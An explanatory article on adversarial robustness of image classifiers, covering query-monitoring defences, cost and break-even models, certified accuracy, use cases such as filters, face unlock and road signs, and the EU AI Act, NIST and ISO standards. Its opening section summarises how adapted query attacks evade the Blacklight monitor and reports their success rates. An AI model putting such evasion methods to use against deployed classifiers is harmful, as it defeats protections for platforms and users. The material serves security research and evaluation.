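An attacker who searches for an adversarial example by querying the classifier submits hundreds of slightly different versions of one picture. Some defences keep a record of recent queries and reject any new image that is too similar to an earlier one. The classifier does not change, so its robust accuracy stays the same, but finding an adversarial example should become much harder.

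Blacklight, a defence of this kind published in 2022, stopped standard attacks completely. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) then tested it against attacks that took the monitoring into account. The adapted attacks first work out how different two queries have to be to avoid a match. They then choose larger steps and more varied samples to keep matches rare, and draw a new sample whenever the defence rejects one. These are the results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images:

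| Attack | Success of the standard version | Success of the adapted version | Queries used by the adapted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 0% | 99% | 2,819 |
| QEBA | 0% | 97% | 1,324 |
| NES | 0% | 96% | 1,585 |
| Square | 0% | 93% | 206 |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 86% | 1,573 |
| SurFree | 0% | 83% | 149 |

The protection from monitoring mostly disappeared once attackers adapted to it, as with the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. Two of the adapted attacks needed only about 150 to 200 queries, so monitoring did not force attackers into a long search.

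Monitoring could still raise an attacker's costs if a match had worse consequences than a rejection. The adapted attacks learn from rejections, but if a platform suspended accounts after a few matches, the attacker would need new accounts to keep learning. The platform would also suspend some honest users, who often upload several nearly identical photographs in a row.

Monitoring might also work better when combined with penalties for flagged content. The line searches that reduce flags produce long runs of nearly identical images, which monitoring is designed to detect, while the larger steps that avoid matches make it harder to approach the decision boundary carefully. Debenedetti and colleagues did not test their attacks against monitoring, so the cost of avoiding both is unclear.

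## What level of robustness would be enough?

The best CIFAR-10 networks withstand the standard attack on about 74% of images. Some researchers consider this level of robustness nearly useless for security. Others think it is worth having where attacks are rare or require substantial resources, and some doubt that the figure measures anything attackers care about.

### The comparison with cryptography

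The argument for near-perfect robustness is that an attacker who can choose among images will use the 26% that are still vulnerable. In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini compared progress in the field with progress in cryptography. He said cryptographers took less than six years to arrive at the cipher AES, which he called "basically perfect". After more than six years of research on adversarial examples, undergraduates were still breaking newly published defences.

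The smallest version of AES has a secret key of 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different keys. A machine that tested a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Robust accuracy r can be put on the same scale by counting how many times the attacker's average number of tries has doubled:

$$b = \log_2\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

At 74%, the attacker needs 3.8 images on average, so b is about 2 bits. Even 99.9% robust accuracy would give only 10 bits.

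Cryptographers can also widen their margin easily, since adding one bit to the key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. The equivalent step for an image classifier is halving the share of vulnerable images from 26% to 13%. That would take 87% robust accuracy, but Bartoldson and colleagues predict a limit of 84% with unlimited compute and the best synthetic images in their study.

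Comparing classifiers with ciphers is somewhat unfair to classifiers, because a cipher's designers can choose any mathematical operation that is hard to reverse, while a classifier has to match human judgement about photographs. A broken cipher also exposes every message, whereas a misclassified picture may do very little harm.

Security also doesn't always need 128 bits. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, or about 13 bits, but a bank card that locks after three wrong guesses gives a thief just a 0.03% chance. If an attacker can try k inputs with independent outcomes, and the defender accepts a probability p that at least one succeeds, the required robust accuracy is

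$$r \ge (1-p)^{1/k}.$$

| Inputs the attacker can try | Needed for at most a 5% chance of success | Needed for at most a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 99.98% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 99.999% |
| 10,000 | 99.9995% | 99.99999% |

No current CIFAR-10 network meets even the weakest of these requirements. The table is based on an attacker who always finds a successful change if one exists, and it does not account for the resources the attempts require.

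### Is a norm budget the right requirement?

Gilmer and colleagues object that real attackers are not limited to small changes, so a classifier that scores well within a norm budget may not stop any of them. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, acknowledge that the norm-bounded attacker is too weak in this respect. They add that it is also too strong, because changing every pixel value freely requires complete control of the input, which someone putting a sticker on a road sign doesn't have.

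They still defend robustness within a norm budget as a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses. An attacker who can change an image in any way can also change it slightly, so a classifier that fails on slight changes cannot resist that attacker. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls norm robustness necessary but not sufficient.

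This reasoning is sound for a classifier that receives uploaded files and has to withstand attack by itself. It is weaker for a camera, since attackers may be unable to make the required changes to individual pixels. It also doesn't extend to whole systems, where another check, such as in-person registration, can stop an attack that fools the classifier.

Mangal and colleagues also argue that nobody has a better requirement that can be proved. Ideally, a classifier would keep its answer for every image that looks the same as the original to a person, but "looks the same" has no formal definition. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make a proof that relied on the second network worthless. Existing methods can handle some larger changes. For example, a rotation moves nearly every pixel, but a single number, the angle, describes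 it, so researchers can bound the angle instead of the change in each pixel.

The guarantee a certificate provides depends on when the defender computes it. Before deployment, certified accuracy on test images is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, provided that images of different classes are at least twice the attacker's perturbation budget apart. The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 is about 42%. If this is measured on 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, implies accuracy under attack of at least 40.5% on new images of the same kind, with 99% confidence. This guarantee assumes that the attacker receives images at random and can only alter them. An attacker who chooses which images to submit can lower accuracy further, so even a proven 42% gives little assurance in that case.

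After deployment, the system can check each new image for a certificate and refuse any image without one or send it to a person. At 8/255, this would probably mean referring more than half of ordinary images. With LipNeXt, at most 18% of CIFAR-10 images would need a referral at its small l2 radius of 0.14. An attacker who exceeds the budget could still get through, because a large change can move an image so far into the wrong class that the wrong label gets a certificate.

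Mangal and colleagues have a professional interest in the answer, since several of them develop certified networks. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) describes three exploitable weaknesses in a certifier that Leino and others had released, two caused by programming errors and one by rounding. Because of one of the programming errors, someone could publish a network with very small weights that the certifier would wrongly pass as robust. Certificates are still useful where attackers really do make small digital changes, but a buyer needs to trust that the certifier's code is correct as well as the theorem behind it.

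### What remains of the "toy" problem

Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, call robustness to small norm-bounded changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade. Their paper is mainly a warning about language models, where researchers cannot agree on what counts as a successful attack. They present norm robustness as the easy case, with a clear goal, a limited attacker and a simple score.

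It is fair to call adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 "largely unsolved", since the best network is still well behind estimated human performance. But the field has made real progress, because plain adversarial training has withstood years of attacks.

Rando and colleagues distinguish between studying real vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding, and they don't conclude that researchers should drop the problem. For advancing understanding, they prefer narrow problems with formal definitions, because progress on them can be measured. On this view, a score of 74% is a useful scientific result even if no product needs protection from changes of 8/255. A paper would be wrong, however, to present such a score as evidence that a product is secure.

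They also describe the opposing view that a system with several layers of defence can be safe enough if it makes failures less likely. They accept that this has protected users, but object that complicated and secret defences are hard for outsiders to test. They warn that language models have become harder to attack on average while their worst-case security has barely improved. Robust accuracy can hide the same problem. Because it is an average over images, it can rise a long way while an attacker who is free to choose the image still succeeds almost every time.

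### Aiming at limited attackers

In his 2022 talk, Carlini listed three possible aims for the field: general robustness, robustness to the worst possible attack, and robustness to practical attacks. He wrote "we still have a chance!" only beside the last. On one slide, he asked, "Who even is the adversary here?"

Carlini's example of a practical defence, from 2019, answers queries normally until a series of them looks like an attack, then refuses to continue. He said he didn't believe this defence works, and asked for more attacks and defences on practical systems. His doubt was reasonable, as adapted attacks later beat Blacklight, a defence of the same type.

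The evidence that this aim is achievable is therefore thin, but current networks can reach the level of robustness it requires. To deter an attacker who wants a profit, a filter only has to make attacks unprofitable. In the previous section's example, blocking half of all attempts is enough if each blocked picture costs the attacker $2. This works only if the defender knows roughly what attackers earn and lose, and the attackers have no private copy of the filter.

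### The defender's break-even

Robust networks are less accurate on clean images, so whether a defender should use one also depends on how common attacks are. If a fraction *a* of all inputs is attacked, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that is 99.5% accurate on clean images and always fails under attack has an error rate of 0.005(1 − *a*) + *a*. A robust network with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy has an error rate of 0.064(1 − *a*) + 0.247*a*. The two rates are equal at *a* ≈ 7.3%, and below that the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes.

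Now suppose an error on an attacked input costs w times as much as one on a clean input. The robust network is the cheaper choice when

$$\frac{a}{1-a} > \frac{A_{\text{ordinary}} - A_{\text{robust}}}{w\,R},$$

where the two A's are clean accuracies and R is the robust network's accuracy under attack. The left side compares the number of attacked inputs with the number of clean ones. With w = 10, the threshold falls to about 0.8%.

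The table applies the formula to three benchmarks. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet rows use the best robust accuracy and the average clean gap of the ten most robust networks in *VanillaBench*.

| Benchmark | Equal costs | Attacked error costs 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.3% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 18% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 33% | 4.7% | 0.5% |

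In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) made the same comparison for the wide network of Mądry and colleagues and found a threshold of about 17% at equal costs. Progress since 2017 has therefore more than halved the share of attacks at which robustness becomes worthwhile on CIFAR-10.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The 75.3% is the original AutoAttack score of MeanSparse. With the corrected 73.1%, the threshold rises slightly, to 7.5%.
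- Attackers always find the best change within the budget. Cruder attackers would sometimes fail against the ordinary network too, which makes robustness less valuable.
- Attackers stay within the budget. Wang's network has only 35.8% accuracy under unfamiliar attacks, and with that figure its threshold is about 15%.
- Attacked images are otherwise typical. If attackers select vulnerable ones, the robust network prevents fewer errors.
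- The share of attacked inputs stays the same whichever network the defender uses.

The defender may also have better options than these two networks. MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary network with a robust one, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. If errors on clean and attacked images matter equally, it is a better choice than the ordinary network when more than 5.8% of inputs are attacked. Bartoldson's network, the most robust on the leaderboard, is better than MixedNUTS only when more than about 27% are attacked. Most defenders who need some robustness would therefore be better off with a network that is slightly less robust than Bartoldson's but makes fewer errors on clean images.

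### When attackers respond to the defence

The last assumption in the list is often wrong, since attackers who want a profit will stop if attacks are no longer profitable. Samsinger and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a game in which the defender picks a model and the attacker decides whether to attack the inputs they control. The game's condition for a profitable attack is the same as the one in the previous section, apart from the fixed cost.

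Suppose that attacking is worthwhile against the ordinary network but not against the robust one, and that active attackers would account for more than 7.3% of inputs. If the defender always uses the robust network, the attackers leave, and the ordinary network would then make fewer errors. But if the defender switches to the ordinary network, the attackers return. Neither choice is stable, so the equilibrium is a mixed strategy, in which each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities.

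With the $2 penalty, attacks stop being profitable once the filter blocks 49.8% of them. The robust network blocks 75.3% and the ordinary one blocks none, so the defender only has to send a random 66% of pictures to the robust network. The average error rate on clean pictures is then 4.4%, compared with 6.4% if every picture goes to the robust network. If the defender announces this policy in advance and uses the robust network for slightly more than 66% of pictures, attackers have no reason to try. This doesn't work against an attacker who has a copy of the robust network.

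Samsinger and colleagues conclude that the maximum share of attacked inputs may be the most influential factor in practice. Defenders rarely know that share, because successful attacks tend to go unnoticed. Samsinger and colleagues also assume that errors on attacked and clean inputs are equally harmful, which is seldom realistic when the attacker wants money or control of a system.

### Filters, faces and road signs

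The CIFAR-10 figures can illustrate how the level of robustness needed depends on the use, although a real filter or face matcher would have different accuracies.

**Content and malware filters.** Suppose a platform receives a million pictures a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. Replacing the ordinary network with the robust one adds about 59,000 errors on harmless pictures and prevents 753 on attacks. The change is worthwhile only if missing an attack is at least 78 times as bad as misjudging a harmless picture. That seems unlikely for ordinary spam but quite possible for images of child abuse. The platform could also use the robust network only for new or suspicious accounts. If a tenth of their uploads are attacks, the robust network is the better choice there even if both kinds of error are equally bad, because it makes fewer errors overall.

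Malware authors can test variants on their own copy of an antivirus product. If an attacker can try 10,000 variants, the product would need 99.9995% robust accuracy to keep the attacker's chance of success below 5%. No known method comes near that against a realistic attacker, so antivirus companies have to rely on frequent updates and on detecting what a program does after it starts. More robustness could still make each attack take more work if the attacker has to restart the search after every update.

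Suppose a phone verifies its user's face and asks for a passcode after five failures. Five attempts are far too few for a query-based attack. Even RayS needed a median of 244 flagged queries against an ordinary network. The lockout therefore provides most of the protection against a thief who has to experiment on the phone itself.

It helps much less against a thief who prepares the attack beforehand on a similar model. Mangal and colleagues mention printed spectacles and T-shirts that have fooled face recognition. To keep the chance of success over five independent attempts below 1%, the matcher would need 99.8% robust accuracy against such attacks. The clean errors do little harm here, because a rejected owner just types the passcode. If a break-in is 1,000 times as harmful as that inconvenience, the robust network is the better choice when more than about one unlocking attempt in 13,000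 is an attack. Partial robustness may well be worth having here, but it offers no protection against a realistic mask or a synthetic face.

**Road signs.** An attacker gets few attempts at a road sign and risks being seen, but a sticker that works can affect every passing car, and a single failure can kill someone. Attacks also seem to be extremely rare. If one sign in a million carries an adversarial sticker, the robust network adds about 59,000 errors per million signs and prevents less than one. To justify that, an error caused by an attack would have to do about 78,000 times as much harm as an ordinary misreading, and an ordinary misreading of a stop sign is already dangerous.

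Clean accuracy and resistance to dirt, glare and snow therefore matter more for this use. A car that combines its camera with a map and slows down at unclear junctions is also protected if someone removes the sign. Adversarial robustness would matter more if one cheap sticker design worked on a whole model range and people copied it, since the share of attacked signs could rise quickly. Mangal and colleagues give another reason to keep working on robust perception. Studies of camera-based control systems have found that more accurate perception allows stronger formal guarantees for the whole system, and that networks trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on inputs where they are locally robust. Such training could help even a car that nobody attacks, provided it does not reduce overall accuracy too much.

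### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but does not specify a level of robust accuracy. The requirement is in Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives in full. The article uses "robustness" mainly to mean resilience to errors and faults, which developers may achieve through backup or fail-safe plans. It names adversarial examples under cybersecurity, and requires developers to take measures against them "where appropriate". The system's instructions must also give its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but the article does not explicitly require them to give accuracy under attack.

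The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes biometric verification that only confirms a claimed identity, so unlocking a phone by face would not by itself bring a system under Article 15. The article does not yet apply to the systems it does cover. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

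One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for robustness, and the amended Act also provides for guidelines on applying the article. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in the provisions and aims to help the people writing those standards and benchmarks.

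The main US document is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2025. It defines terms and classifies attacks and defences. NIST described the first edition as voluntary guidelines, so companies do not have to reach a particular score. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports that the agency also warned of serious limits to the available defences and urged researchers to develop better ones.

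The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals more directly with measurement. Part 1 (2021) surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, and Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, including the proofs behind certified accuracy. The series does not set a general pass mark.

The required level of robustness varies so much with the number of attempts and the harm from each failure that a single pass mark would make little sense. A standard could require developers to state which input changes they tested, how many attempts an attacker gets and what chance of a successful attack they accept. An auditor could then check the claim with an adaptive attack. Under the present wording, a developer has to decide what is "appropriate", and a regulator who disagrees has no agreed test to apply.
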